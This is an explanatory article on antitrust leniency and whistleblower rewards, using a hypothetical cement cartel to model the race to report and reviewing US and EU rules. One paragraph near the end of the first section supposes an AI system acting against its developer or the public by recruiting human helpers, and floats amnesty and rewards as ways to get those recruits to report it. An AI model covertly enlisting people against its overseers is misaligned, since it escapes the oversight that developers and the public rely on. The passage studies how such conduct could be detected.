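# Leniency programs and whistleblower rewards as ways to break conspiracies from within

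## Why secret agreements hold, and what an offer to defectors changes

A leniency program is a published promise to reduce or cancel penalties for a member of a conspiracy who reports it and cooperates with the authorities. Full leniency, which cancels the penalty entirely, is called immunity or amnesty. A whistleblower reward is a government payment, often a share of the penalty or recovery, to a person whose information led to it. Competition authorities use leniency against cartels, which are groups of rival firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. The United States pays rewards to people who expose fraud against the government or violations of securities law. Both tools depend on people inside a secret agreement or close to it, who are usually best placed to prove it.

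### A bargain that no court will enforce

Suppose three firms make all the cement in a region. When they compete, the price falls close to cost. If they agree to keep it high, they earn an extra $30 million a year between them, or $10 million each. The agreement benefits all three, but each could do better by breaking it. A firm that secretly cuts its price a little while the other two hold theirs will take most of the customers, and nearly all of the extra $30 million, until its partners find out.

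Firms with a lawful joint venture would deal with this temptation by signing a contract and suing anyone who broke it. The cement makers have no such remedy. In Europe, Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) prohibits price-fixing agreements and makes them "automatically void", and a firm that complained to a judge about a partner's secret discounts would also be confessing to its own offence. The economist Spagnolo concludes more generally in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that an illegal agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to comply without an outside authority compelling it.

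Members keep to the agreement mainly because of future profit. If the other two firms respond to cheating by going back to competition, the cheat makes $30 million in one year instead of $10 million, then loses $10 million in every year that follows. Its $20 million advantage is gone two years later. A patient firm that expects the cartel to last will therefore keep to the agreed price. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) states the general rule that collusion can survive where the future profit a cheat gives up outweighs the immediate gain. A conspiracy's stability condition is the inequality that must hold for each member to prefer staying in to cheating or reporting. The game theory of defection is largely the study of what shifts this condition. Adding members, for instance, makes it harder to meet. With six cement makers instead of three, each earns only $5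 million a year from the agreement, while cheating still brings in about $30 million, so the cheat stays ahead for five years instead of two.

The threat of a price war deters cheating only if other cartel members notice it, so members put a good deal of effort into watching each other. The legal scholar Leslie, in *Cartels, Agency Costs, and Finding Virtue in Faithless Agents*, lists auditors, accounting systems, deposits that cheaters forfeit, fines and private procedures for settling disputes. Price wars also hurt the firms that start them, and Levenstein and Suslow report that successful cartels much prefer regular reporting or a joint sales agency. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of how long cartels last, similarly finds that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheaters were significantly more likely to break up for internal reasons, while those with a plan for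 compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to. Causation may partly run from trouble to retaliation, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish.

Trust makes secret agreements easier to maintain. Leslie describes executives who befriend their competitors, make goodwill gestures and come to think of themselves as a group with its own norms of cooperation. Once they trust each other, they are less tempted to cheat and need less auditing.

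Cartels often last for years, although economists long argued that cheating would wreck most of them without much help from the state. Across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, the average cartel lasted about five years. Many collapsed within a year, but many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted decades. These figures cover only discovered cartels, and prosecutors in effect selected some of the samples, so the typical life of an undiscovered cartel is unknown.

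### Why a large fine can deter so little

Price fixing is hard to detect from prices alone, because rivals charge similar prices whether they are competing fiercely or colluding. Leslie gives two examples of how much detection can depend on luck. US officials suspected the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's of colluding but could not prove it until Christie's handed over some 500 pages of documents, mostly its former chief executive's handwritten notes. In the market for lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, the authorities suspected nothing. The FBI came to the agribusiness firm Archer Daniels Midland to look for a saboteur whom a manager, Mark Whitacre, had invented to embezzle money. Whitacre panicked and told the agents about the lysine cartel to draw attention away from himself. He went on to tape his bosses, and the lysine firms eventually paid over $100 million in criminal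 fines.

The detection probability is the chance, in a given period, that the authorities discover a conspiracy and punish its members. The penalty is what a member then pays, and the expected penalty is the one multiplied by the other. Let each cement maker face a 15 percent chance per year of a $40 million fine:

0.15 × $40 million = $6 million a year, against a gain of $10 million a year.

Collusion is still profitable even though the fine is four times the annual profit from it. To cancel the $10 million gain, the authority would have to raise the fine to about $67 million, which is the gain divided by the 15 percent probability of being fined. If the true probability were 5 percent, the fine would have to be $200 million.

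Fifteen percent is within the range of earlier estimates from the United States and Europe, which run from roughly 10 to 23 percent a year. Galano and García Oré (2026) review these estimates in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, which sets out the same benchmark, illegal profit divided by the probability of detection. Their own estimate for Peru is higher, at 18 to 31 percent. Researchers mostly infer such rates from how long detected cartels lasted. Undetected cartels are missing from the data, so Galano and García Oré treat the results as upper bounds.

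Actual fines often fall short of the benchmark. Hoffmann-La Roche paid the US government $500 million for its part in the vitamins cartel, a record at the time, but Department of Justice guidelines recommended at least $1.3 billion (Harrington, 2022, *Developing More Vigorous Anti-Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence*). By one estimate, the cartel members' US fines and damages totaled 86 percent of what they had overcharged American customers. At that level, the cartel would have made money in the United States even if its members had been certain of getting caught.

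### Relief, payment and two kinds of informant

Authorities can raise fines or hire more investigators, but they can also use what the conspirators know. Spagnolo points out that cartel members inevitably collect evidence of each other's guilt, because they have to coordinate and check up on each other. Unlike a lone burglar, who can make sure that nobody sees him, the cement makers need sales reports and meetings to keep each other from cheating, and these also prove that the cartel exists.

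Without a leniency program, firms keep that proof to themselves, because a firm that confesses pays its own $40 million fine and gives up $10 million a year. Suppose the authority promises immunity only to the first firm to report. A firm that was already planning to undercut its partners can then report them on the same day and avoid the fine. Even a firm that would prefer to keep colluding now has to worry that another will report first, leaving it to face the $40 million fine without immunity.

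Harrington (2006), in *Corporate Leniency Programs and the Role of the Antitrust Authority*, describes two outcomes that can each sustain themselves in this situation: either no firm reports because each expects the others to keep quiet, or every firm hurries to confess because each expects another to. The second is the race to report, the pressure to confess first that arises when only the first reporter gets full protection. Which outcome prevails depends on what the firms believe about each other, so the offer acts on the trust that held the cartel together. Laboratory evidence from Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues supports this reading. *Trust and Deterrence* reports that when immunity was on offer, deterrence came mainly from the fear that a partner would report.

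Spagnolo adds a point that he considers crucial and often disregarded. A cartel has to meet two conditions: joining it must be profitable after expected penalties, and staying loyal must be better than defecting. Ordinary fines work on the first. Leniency works on the second, and can break it with penalties far below the level that would make collusion unprofitable. The $40 million fine, which was too small to put the cement makers off, might be enough once each of them has reason to fear the other two. (Spagnolo is candid that he holds strong views on the subject and that his survey reflects them.)

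Harrington suggests several reasons a firm might confess to a cartel that nobody suspects. New managers may decide that the scheme they inherited is not worth the risk, or senior executives may discover that subordinates have been fixing prices to improve their bonuses. Profits from collusion may disappear after a new competitor arrives, or the potential penalty may grow each year until it exceeds what the firm still hopes to earn. If none of these happens, he thinks the incentive to confess is likely to be weak.

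So far the informant has been a member of the cartel. An informant who took part in the wrongdoing is a participant informant, and one who only saw it is a bystander. An accountant at one of the cement firms who comes across the secret sales reports has committed no offence, so a promise of immunity is worth nothing to her. But she could lose her job for informing, and money could make up for that. In Harrington's 2022 article, participants are offered leniency and everyone else is offered rewards, but participants could be offered both. Leslie argues for giving the employees who carry out a price-fixing scheme a bounty as well as immunity from criminal and civil liability.

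The U.S. Department of Justice introduced antitrust leniency in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993. Its current *Leniency Policy* covers companies, their cooperating staff, and individuals who come forward on their own. Prosecutors have traded lighter treatment for testimony for centuries, but usually case by case, with suspects they had already caught. With antitrust leniency, the authority publishes the terms in advance and aims them mainly at conspirators it has not yet identified.

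The False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the federal government, is much older. Its 1863 version already offered a bounty to people who sued in the government's name, so it was also called the Informer's Act, according to Mondaq's *Lincoln's Law Turns 160*. In such a case, known as a qui tam suit, a private person (the relator) sues on the government's behalf for a share of what is recovered. *Qui Tam*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists the maximum share as 30 percent if the government declines to take over the case, and lower if it steps in. The act also bars copycat suits, so relators too have a reason to file quickly.

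The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the newest of the three programs. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Report to Congress*. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the program awards 10 to 30 percent of the monetary sanctions to people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million.

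| Program | Offer | Main kind of informant | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust leniency | Relief from punishment | Participant | 1978 |
| False Claims Act | Payment (share of the recovery) | Bystander, though some participants qualify | 1863 |
| SEC whistleblower program | Payment (share of the sanctions) | Bystander, though some participants qualify | 2010 |

### Finding, convicting, ending and preventing

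Harrington distinguishes four things that a leniency program can do, and rewards can do them too. It can help the authorities detect a conspiracy they did not know about, as Whitacre's disclosure did in the lysine case. It can help them convict members they already suspect, which the Christie's papers made possible. It can end existing conspiracies by making them less stable, sometimes without the authorities ever hearing of them. And it can deter people from forming new ones. Spagnolo ranks deterrence well above the rest, because a cartel that never forms overcharges nobody and costs nothing to prosecute.

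The number of confessions is the easiest statistic for authorities to report, but it is mainly evidence of how well a program helps them find and convict conspirators. It is a poor guide to whether the program ends conspiracies, because a firm has more reason to confess once collusion has stopped being profitable or has collapsed, and some of the cartels counted had already ended before anyone confessed.

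The number of cartels caught can be a completely misleading measure of how well a leniency program prevents them. Suppose there were 100 cartels and the authorities caught 10 a year, and with a leniency program they now catch 20. There may still be 100 cartels, in which case the detection rate has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The number of cartels may instead have fallen to 50, which would mean the rate has quadrupled to 40 percent. Or the program may have done nothing, and there are now 200 cartels and the rate is still 10 percent. Spagnolo adds that if a program deterred every cartel, the number of cases would drop to zero.

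Harrington argues that competition authorities neglect deterrence because their staff gain credit for what others can observe, which includes convictions but not cartels that never formed. Researchers have tried to estimate deterrence indirectly. Davies and Ormosi estimate, on what they regard as cautious assumptions, that the harm from detected cartels is at most one sixth of the total potential harm, and that deterrence removes at least twice as much harm as detection does. *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, by Bos, Davies and colleagues, instead examines how much cartels overcharge. In its model, effective enforcement leaves fewer cartels with very low or very high overcharges. Both methods depend heavily on modelling assumptions, but they address deterrence, which matters more than the number of convictions.

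A government or an AI developer could in principle extend the same two offers, amnesty and payment, to recruits, meaning people who knowingly or unknowingly carry out tasks for an AI system that is acting against its developer's or the public's interests. Hardly anyone has tested whether either offer, or a mix of the two, would lead recruits to report the system, or whether the risk of being reported would make it harder for the system to find willing help. The answer depends in part on how closely a recruit's position resembles that of a cement maker whose two partners might confess.

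## When reporting pays: the game theory of defection

A simple numerical example shows how immunity and rewards affect a cartel's stability condition. It has two cement makers instead of three, because the race to report is easiest to follow with a single rival. The figures are hypothetical and in millions of dollars.

### What loyalty is worth

Economists model a cartel as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice every year and can respond to what happened the year before. In a cartel of two firms, each earns an extra profit of C, compared with competition, in a year of collusion. A firm that undercuts its partner while the partner still charges the agreed price earns an extra profit of D that year. The cartel then collapses and the firms compete, so the extra profit falls to 0. In any year of collusion the authority detects the cartel with probability p, and each member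 then pays a fine of F. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar due next year, so a patient firm has a d close to 1.

Let C = 10, D = 18, F = 60, p = 0.1 and d = 0.9. A firm that cheats makes 18 because it captures most of the 20 that the two firms would have shared. The expected fine, pF, is 6 a year.

Call the value of belonging to this cartel V. This year a member earns C and expects to pay pF. With probability 1 − p the authority finds nothing, and next year the member is back where it started, in a cartel worth V, which it discounts by d. So:

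V = C − pF + d(1 − p)V

V = (C − pF) / (1 − d(1 − p)) = (10 − 6) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 4 / 0.19 ≈ 21.05

Detection lowers V both by bringing a fine and by ending the cartel. Without enforcement, the same cartel would be worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. A 10 percent chance of detection therefore removes almost four fifths of its value, but the firms still prefer colluding to competing.

In the formula, a conviction ends collusion for good, as it does in Chen and Harrington's *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* (2007). In Aubert, Rey and Kovacic's *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (2005), firms pay their fines and continue colluding. Under that assumption, V would be 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40, which would greatly change the reward needed to break the cartel.

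### The temptation to leave

A firm that undercuts its partner and says nothing makes 18 this year. It can still be convicted for the meetings it attended, so its expected payoff is 18 − 6 = 12. If it also reports and gets immunity, it keeps the full 18, and it loses nothing by reporting because the price cut would have ended the cartel anyway. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) notes that later models treat undercutting and reporting together as the relevant form of betrayal.

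| What the firm does | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stays loyal | V | 21.05 |
| Undercuts and stays silent | D − pF | 12 |
| Undercuts and reports, with immunity | D | 18 |
| Undercuts and reports, with immunity and a reward R | D + R | 18 + R |

The cartel is stable if V is at least as large as the best payoff from leaving. Here neither silent cheating nor immunity pays more than V, so the cartel holds unless the authority adds a reward of more than about 3.05.

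Immunity raises the payoff from betrayal by pF, the fine a silent cheat would expect to pay. It can therefore break only cartels for which V lies between D − pF and D. Aubert and colleagues conclude that leniency without rewards works only on cartels that were already fragile. If the cement makers were less patient, with a discount factor between about 0.74 and 0.86, immunity would break their cartel. Below that range the cartel would collapse even without immunity, and above it the members would value their future profits too much to give them up.

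The same reasoning suggests a step an authority could take without a leniency program. Spagnolo recommends that it publicly promise not to pursue firms that have undercut the cartel's price. In the example, that promise would also raise the silent cheat's payoff from 12 to 18, but the authority would receive no evidence in return.

### The race to report

The calculation so far assumes that a loyal firm's partner will stay silent. If the firm doubts this, loyalty is worth less than 21.05.

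Suppose both firms have set the agreed price for the year, so each will earn its 10 whatever happens next. Each then decides whether to report, without knowing the other's choice. Only the first reporter gets immunity. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay half of 60.

If both firms stay silent, each expects to pay 6 and has a 90 percent chance of keeping a cartel worth 21.05 next year. Silence is therefore worth −6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 21.05 = 11.05 to each firm. A firm that reports alone pays nothing but ends the cartel.

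| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 11.05 | −60 |
| Firm reports | 0 | −30 |

Let q be the probability that the rival reports. Silence is then worth 11.05(1 − q) − 60q, and reporting is worth −30q. Reporting is better when

30q > 11.05(1 − q), or q > 11.05 / 41.05 ≈ 0.27.

So a firm that would never have reported for immunity alone should report once it sees more than about a 27 percent chance of betrayal. The threshold is this low because a betrayed firm loses so much.

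These payoffs produce the two equilibria Harrington described, outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Each firm does best by matching the other, since staying silent yields 11.05 rather than 0 when the other is silent, and reporting limits the loss to 30 rather than 60 when the other reports. Both firms would prefer the silent equilibrium, but neither can bring it about alone.

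The game theorists Harsanyi and Selten proposed a way to compare the riskiness of such equilibria. In a symmetric game like this one, the safer choice is the one that does better on average if a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to report or stay silent. Reporting then costs 15 on average and silence about 24.5, so reporting is safer even though mutual silence pays better. Using this idea in his 2004 model, Spagnolo found that even moderate leniency always makes collusion riskier, and more so when only the first reporter can benefit.

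The example also shows why the first-reporter rule matters. If a firm whose partner has reported can still report second and have half its fine cancelled, betrayal costs it 30 instead of 60, and the tipping point rises from 27 to about 42 percent. If the authority forgave the second firm completely, a silent firm could wait for news of a betrayal and then confess without paying a fine, so it would have no reason to go first.

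Spagnolo himself points out an awkward feature of these models. If firms know everything in advance and nothing changes, they either never form the cartel or never report it. The only confessions would come from cartels that already existed when the authority announced its program. Real confessions therefore require something to change while the cartel is running, and one important change is in the risk of conviction.

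### Leniency once an investigation has begun

Suppose investigators visit the two cement makers, and the chance of conviction this year rises above its usual 10 percent. If the case fails, the cartel will continue as before. At a 20 percent chance of conviction, mutual silence is worth only about 3.2, and a firm should report if it thinks its rival is more than 10 percent likely to do so. Above 24 percent, mutual silence is worth less than zero, and each firm should report whatever it expects the other to do.

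Harrington modelled a conviction risk that fluctuates in this way. According to Spagnolo, the results show firms under investigation rushing to confess when the risk is high and refusing to cooperate when it is low. In that model, all the firms know the current risk. If each firm has to estimate it separately, a firm may confess even when it thinks the case against it is weak.

Suppose one cement maker's lawyers put the risk at 10 percent. The firm then has no reason to confess as long as its partner stays silent. But the partner has different documents and may have heard different questions from the investigators. If the first firm thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its partner's lawyers have put the risk above 24 percent, it should report, because one in three exceeds the 27 percent threshold. The partner may have the same worry about the first firm, so both can end up confessing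 even when each has reassuring advice.

An authority can exploit this uncertainty by keeping its evidence secret. In the model of *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, only the authority knows how strong its case is, and it can obtain confessions even when it opened the investigation knowing it had no chance of finding hard evidence.

In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2003) examine whether to offer leniency at all once an investigation has begun. In their model, the antitrust authority divides a fixed budget between reviewing more industries and winning the cases it opens. The cartel agrees in advance on prices and on how to respond if investigators arrive. Its members can deny everything, which forces the authority to spend another period building a case that may fail. Or they can all confess, pay a reduced fine, compete for one period and then go back to colluding.

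Under Motta and Polo's formula, with the cement makers' C, F and d, a cartel has reason to confess once the authority's chance of proving its case exceeds about 30 percent, provided that confessing cancels the fine. If confessing only halves the fine, the cartel does better to deny even when conviction is certain, because denial delays the penalty and ties up the investigators for longer.

Motta and Polo conclude that an authority short of resources should cancel the fine for firms that confess under investigation, since confessions make convictions certain and free staff for new cases. They regard this as a second-best policy, for use only when the authority can't deter cartels through reviews and full fines. An authority with hardly any resources will get no confessions, because firms do not fear conviction.

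They also find that leniency has no effect if it is available only before an investigation. This result depends on their assumption that a firm cannot be convicted once it has undercut its partners. A firm that cheats without reporting then already makes 18 in the example, so immunity adds nothing. Spagnolo considers the assumption unrealistic, and he and Aubert and colleagues drop it in their own models, where leniency before an investigation does help to break cartels. Their models seem closer to the law, which punishes the agreement itself even if a firm later cuts its price.

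In *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, Chen and Rey (2012) find that some leniency is always desirable before an investigation begins, and that the authority should keep offering it after one begins if its investigations are unlikely to succeed without a confession.

### Paying firms and paying their staff

A reward can break a cartel that immunity alone leaves intact. In *Divide et Impera* (2004), Spagnolo calls programs "moderate" if they only reduce or cancel penalties, and "courageous" if they also pay the first reporter out of the other members' fines. He shows that a courageous program could in theory prevent every cartel with finite fines and no inspections. Fear of being reported would deter firms from forming cartels, so the authority would never have to pay a reward.

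The cement makers' example shows how much this could save. The table gives the smallest fine that would prevent their cartel under each policy, with p, C, D and d unchanged. The last row assumes that the reporter receives its partner's entire fine.

| What prevents the cartel | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| Collusion no longer makes a profit | 100 |
| Undercutting silently beats loyalty | 81 |
| Undercutting and reporting with immunity beats loyalty | 66 |
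| Undercutting and reporting with immunity and the partner's fine beats loyalty | 23 |

The actual fine in the example is 60, which is large enough only for the last policy. These figures illustrate Spagnolo's point that leniency can work with lower penalties.

The necessary reward depends on what happens after a conviction. It was about 3 in the main example, but it rises to 40 − 18 = 22 if firms resume collusion after paying their fines, as Aubert and colleagues assume. In their model, the necessary reward also grows without limit as firms become more patient, because a reporter gives up an endless stream of profit. If conviction ends the cartel for good, the reward in the example never has to exceed 22, however patient the firms are.

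Paying firms that broke the law raises practical problems. Motta and Polo think such payments are generally politically impossible. Aubert and colleagues worry that a promise of a very large sum may not be credible, although paying it from other firms' fines would help. Firms might also treat the reward as income, colluding every year, taking turns to report, and sharing the proceeds.

Aubert and colleagues calculate that, with two firms, this scheme would pay better than ordinary collusion only if the reward exceeded (1 − 2p)F, which is 48 in the example. Spagnolo argues that conspirators cannot exploit a reward if it is no larger than the fines their partners pay. But a reward of 50, paid out of a fine of 60, would meet his limit and still exceed 48. The scheme fails instead because the authority would have to keep rewarding the same industry year after year without noticing. Aubert and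 colleagues consider that extremely unrealistic and assume that an industry stays under close scrutiny after any report.

One argument for paying bounties to individuals is that a firm can collude only through people, and each employee who knows about the cartel could report it. To keep them quiet, the firm has to pay every one of them as much as the bounty, while the authority would pay only one bounty.

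Suppose three managers at each cement maker know about the cartel and, for simplicity, each holds the job for one year. If a firm pays them H a year in total to keep quiet, staying in the cartel is worth (4 − H) / 0.19 to the firm. A firm that reports with immunity makes 18 and owes its managers nothing, so the cartel breaks once H exceeds 0.58, or about $200,000 for each manager. Without corporate immunity, a firm that undercuts must still buy its managers' silence, and the bounty would have to be about $710,000 to break the cartel. Rewarding the firm instead of its managers would take just over $3 million.

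Bounties and corporate leniency thus strengthen each other, perhaps the most useful result in the paper. The effect is even clearer when managers keep their jobs for life. A bounty alone then has no effect on the temptation to cheat, because a firm that cheats owes its managers as much hush money in total as one that sticks to the agreement. If the firm can also get immunity, it can report and avoid both the fine and the hush money. The cartel then breaks down once the bounties add up to more than the reward that would have been needed to get the firm itself to report.

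These results assume that the authority can protect informants from retaliation. Where it cannot, it must offer a larger bounty to get the same effect, because the bounty also has to cover the harm the manager expects to suffer. The manager must also believe that the authority will pay.

### How leniency can help conspirators

The most obvious danger of leniency is that it lowers the cost of getting caught. A two-firm cartel might follow Motta and Polo's plan of confessing at every investigation and then resuming collusion. Each firm earns a profit of 10 a year, and the authority has a 10 percent chance of reviewing the industry each year. A review costs each firm that year's profit plus its fine. At the full fine of 60, the cartel is worth (10 − 0.1 × 70) / 0.1 = 30 to each member. This rises to 90 if the authority waives the fine for every firm that confesses, and to 60 if only one of the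 two gets immunity, since each then expects to pay half the fine.

Motta and Polo accept that their policy would lead some firms to collude when full fines would have deterred them. They think the extra convictions are worth it when resources are scarce. Limiting immunity to one firm reduces the problem. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* recommends a stricter rule, granting immunity only if a single member reports, so firms that planned to confess together would get none.

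Emons finds a related problem when firms can choose how many markets to rig. Normally they would limit the number, because rigging more markets makes a conviction more likely and the fine larger. But if investigations are rare and leniency remains available after they start, firms may plan to confess whenever investigators arrive. They then have no reason to limit themselves, so they collude in every market. If they are patient enough, leniency does not deter them at all.

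Partial leniency can also make a cartel more stable. Chen and Harrington simulated cartels that choose their own prices, knowing that sudden price changes attract suspicion. Full leniency always made collusion harder, and it could reduce prices even where a cartel still formed. Partial leniency could make collusion easier than no leniency, and raise prices. They counted the US program as partial because a firm with immunity escaped the government's fine but still owed damages to its customers, as Chen and Harrington (2005) noted in a draft of the same paper.

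Suppose, for example, that the first cement maker to report has only half its fine cancelled. Neither firm will report while the cartel is intact, because undercutting the other and reporting would bring 18 − 30, a loss of 12. But once a price cut has ended the cartel, the firms have no future cartel profits to protect. If each now expects the other to report, both will hurry to report, because the first pays 30 and the second pays 60. A firm that cuts its price must therefore expect to pay at least 30, compared with only 6 without the program, so it has more reason to keep to the cartel's price. In this example, the program would have to cancel more than 90 percent of the fine to make a cheat who reports better off than a silent cheat was before.

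Conspirators can even use the threat of reporting to enforce their bargain. Buccirossi and Spagnolo studied this in one-off corrupt deals, and Spagnolo summarizes the argument. For example, a builder might bribe an official for a permit. Once the official has the money, he has no reason to deliver, and the builder cannot credibly threaten to report him if that means facing the full penalty himself. Leniency makes the threat credible because a cheated builder could report the official and face little punishment. The official knows this, so he issues the permit, and a deal that neither side could have trusted becomes possible.

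A large enough reward removes this problem, because the builder would gain from reporting the official even after receiving the permit. He could not credibly promise to keep quiet, so the official would be foolish to take the bribe. Here too, the risk comes from leniency that is too modest.

Spagnolo finds a similar danger in public procurement. European and US rules void and rerun a tender if the bids turn out to be rigged, so a firm that undercuts its fellow bidders and then reports them would lose the contract it had won. Its partners can still threaten to report if it undercuts them. The rules strengthen bid rigging in particular, because in an ordinary market a firm that cheats on its cartel can keep the sales it has already made.

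Leniency also affects the work of the authority. Chang and Harrington (2009), in *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization*, modelled officials who care about their careers and have limited time. Leniency would reduce the number of cartels if officials kept pursuing other cases as before. But the extra caseload leads them to pursue fewer cases that have no informant, and the number of cartels can then rise.

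The effect could be large. If the chance of detection fell from 10 to 5 percent, the cement makers' cartel would be worth about 48 to each member instead of 21. Each would then report only if it saw at least a 56 percent chance of betrayal, up from 27 percent. Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, find that the harm is most likely when penalties are low and leniency cases take as much work as other cases. Unstable cartels still suffer because their members fear the race to report, but stable cartels, which mainly fear detection by other means, may last longer.

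Other side effects look less serious. Aubert and colleagues show that firms may keep incriminating documents so that they have something to trade if the cartel breaks down. Both firms would keep them only if the reward exceeded the fine, and doing so makes the cartel less stable than destroying them would. Bounties may also lead firms to keep unproductive employees who know too much, but the cost of this falls mostly on firms that collude.

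### Whether ringleaders should qualify

Some programs refuse immunity to the firm that organized the cartel. One reason is fairness, since many people would object if the instigator went free while the firms it recruited paid fines. Another is deterrence. The ringleader cannot get immunity by reporting the cartel, but the other firms can, so every firm would prefer that somebody else took the lead. Aubert and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage potential instigators and leave some cartels without an organizer.

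Aubert and colleagues favor admitting ringleaders to reward programs. Critics fear that a firm might set up a cartel just to report it and collect a reward. Aubert and colleagues reply that this possibility would be useful because it would make firms extremely wary of any invitation to collude.

Ringleaders also tend to know the most. In Kobayashi's model of plea bargaining, as Spagnolo describes it, prosecutors may do best by offering the most generous deal to the most culpable defendant if that person has the best evidence against the rest. Spagnolo expects the same logic to apply to leniency, but he adds that other cartel members could anticipate the ringleader's temptation to report and give it a larger share of the profits, so that it would have more to lose.

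Excluding a ringleader from immunity can also stop the race to report, as the cement makers show. If one of them is the ringleader, it would pay the full 60 after reporting, so it stays silent. The other firm knows this and no longer fears being reported. Silence is then worth 11.05 to it and reporting is worth 0, so it stays silent too, at least until an investigation makes conviction much more likely.

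If the ringleader of a ten-firm cartel could not get leniency, the other nine firms would still have reason to fear each other, so less would be lost than in a smaller cartel. The case for excluding ringleaders is strongest where a conspiracy has many members and could not have started without an organizer. In a small conspiracy whose leader holds most of the evidence, the exclusion protects the leader.

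## Antitrust leniency: the rules and the field evidence

Many leniency programs let a firm claim its place in the queue before its application is complete. Suppose a lawyer for one of the two cement makers finds the secret sales reports during a routine review. She may need months to find out how long the cartel has run and who took part, and the other cement maker could confess in the meantime.

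### From marker to immunity

The lawyer first asks the authority for a marker, which reserves first place for a limited time, even against a competitor that calls an hour later. In the United States, she has to identify her client and the industry and say that she has found signs of a criminal antitrust violation. If first place is still free, the Department of Justice commonly gives her 30 days to investigate, and it can extend the deadline.

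To keep the place it has reserved, the firm must then give the authority its documents and an account of what its witnesses know, and admit that it took part. If the authority is satisfied, it signs a conditional promise not to prosecute. The firm must leave the cartel and keep cooperating, often for years, by answering requests for documents and bringing its staff to interviews and, if necessary, to court. The promise becomes final only when the firm has done all this. The promise can also protect employees who cooperate.

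The second cement maker to report gets no leniency in the United States, but it can plead guilty and bargain for a smaller fine. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, instead publishes a scale of discounts: 30 to 50 percent for the first firm to add significant evidence after the immunity applicant, 20 to 30 percent for the next, and up to 20 percent for the rest. According to *Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012), a late applicant with new information can earn a reduction at any point until the Commission's final decision. As the cement example showed, a large discount for the second firm makes each firm less afraid that another will report first, which weakens the race to report, but it also brings the authority more evidence.

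Britain has recently increased the advantage of being the first firm to come forward. Under guidance from October 2025, only the first firm to put down a marker before an investigation begins can be certain of full protection. This shields the firm from fines, criminal prosecution, disqualification of directors and exclusion from public contracts, according to *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, a review of enforcement in 2025 by the law firm A&O Shearman.

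### The reforms of 1993, 2002 and 2022

Under the original US program of 1978, prosecutors decided case by case whether to give a confessing firm immunity, and they granted none once an investigation had started. The 1993 revision changed both rules. Emons describes the new policy as a commitment to the first firm to confess, available even after an investigation begins. Immunity became automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that the Justice Department did not know about. After an investigation had started, the first firm to confess could still get immunity if the department lacked the evidence to convict it.

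In April 2022 the department began requiring firms to report promptly after discovering the offence and to prove that they did. Discovery is dated from when the board or the company's lawyers first learn of the cartel, so a firm whose sales managers hid the scheme for ten years can still qualify. The revision also requires firms to improve their compliance programs and make their best efforts to repair the harm.

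The new condition gives the cement maker's lawyer a reason to hurry even if she is sure the other firm will stay silent. It could also backfire, because if her predecessor found the reports a year ago and did nothing, the firm can no longer count on immunity and may prefer to keep quiet.

The EU introduced leniency in 1996, with much the same weakness as the first US program. Gärtner and Zhou explain that the Commission had discretion over fine reductions, and that the rules barred ringleaders from full immunity. Since February 2002, the first firm to report before an investigation has received immunity automatically. Ringleaders can qualify too, provided they did not coerce others into joining.

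| | US since 1993 | EU, 1996–2002 | EU since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to report, no investigation yet | Automatic immunity | Discretionary reduction | Automatic immunity |
| First to report after an investigation starts | Immunity if the evidence is still too weak to convict | Discretionary reduction | Usually a discount |
| Later applicants | Plea bargain | Discretionary reduction | Discount for useful new evidence |
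| Ringleaders | Excluded | Excluded from full immunity | Eligible unless they coerced others |

Leniency applications rose sharply after the US reform. Harrington, in *Leniency Programs*, counts 17 under the old rules, about one a year, and puts the rate afterwards at one or two a month. Heavier fines may explain some of the increase, since the United States had revised its sentencing guidelines for companies in 1991. The timing makes it hard to separate the effect of fines from that of more certain leniency, although the size of the jump suggests that certainty mattered a good deal.

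In *25 Years of Leniency Programs*, Borrell, García and colleagues (2019) found that leniency featured in 94 percent of the European Commission's cartel decisions between 1998 and 2014. They also report that the Commission opened its investigation after a leniency application in 60 of 89 cases.

Counts like these establish that firms use the programs, but not that there are now fewer cartels.

### Inferring the number of hidden cartels

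Household surveys can measure how common burglary is, but surveys work badly for price fixing because customers seldom know that a cartel has overcharged them and firms have no reason to answer honestly. Economists therefore have to study the cartels that authorities discover, which may differ from the rest. Harrington and Wei try to bound the resulting bias in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*

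One way around the problem is to track the number of discoveries over time. Suppose ten new cartels form every year, the authority finds 10 percent of existing cartels each year, and cartels end only when the authority finds them. The number of cartels settles at 100, with ten discoveries a year. Then a leniency program doubles the detection rate to 20 percent.

| | Before | First year | Long run, if 10 still form each year | Long run, if only 6 form each year |
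|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels at the start of the year | 100 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Discoveries that year | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

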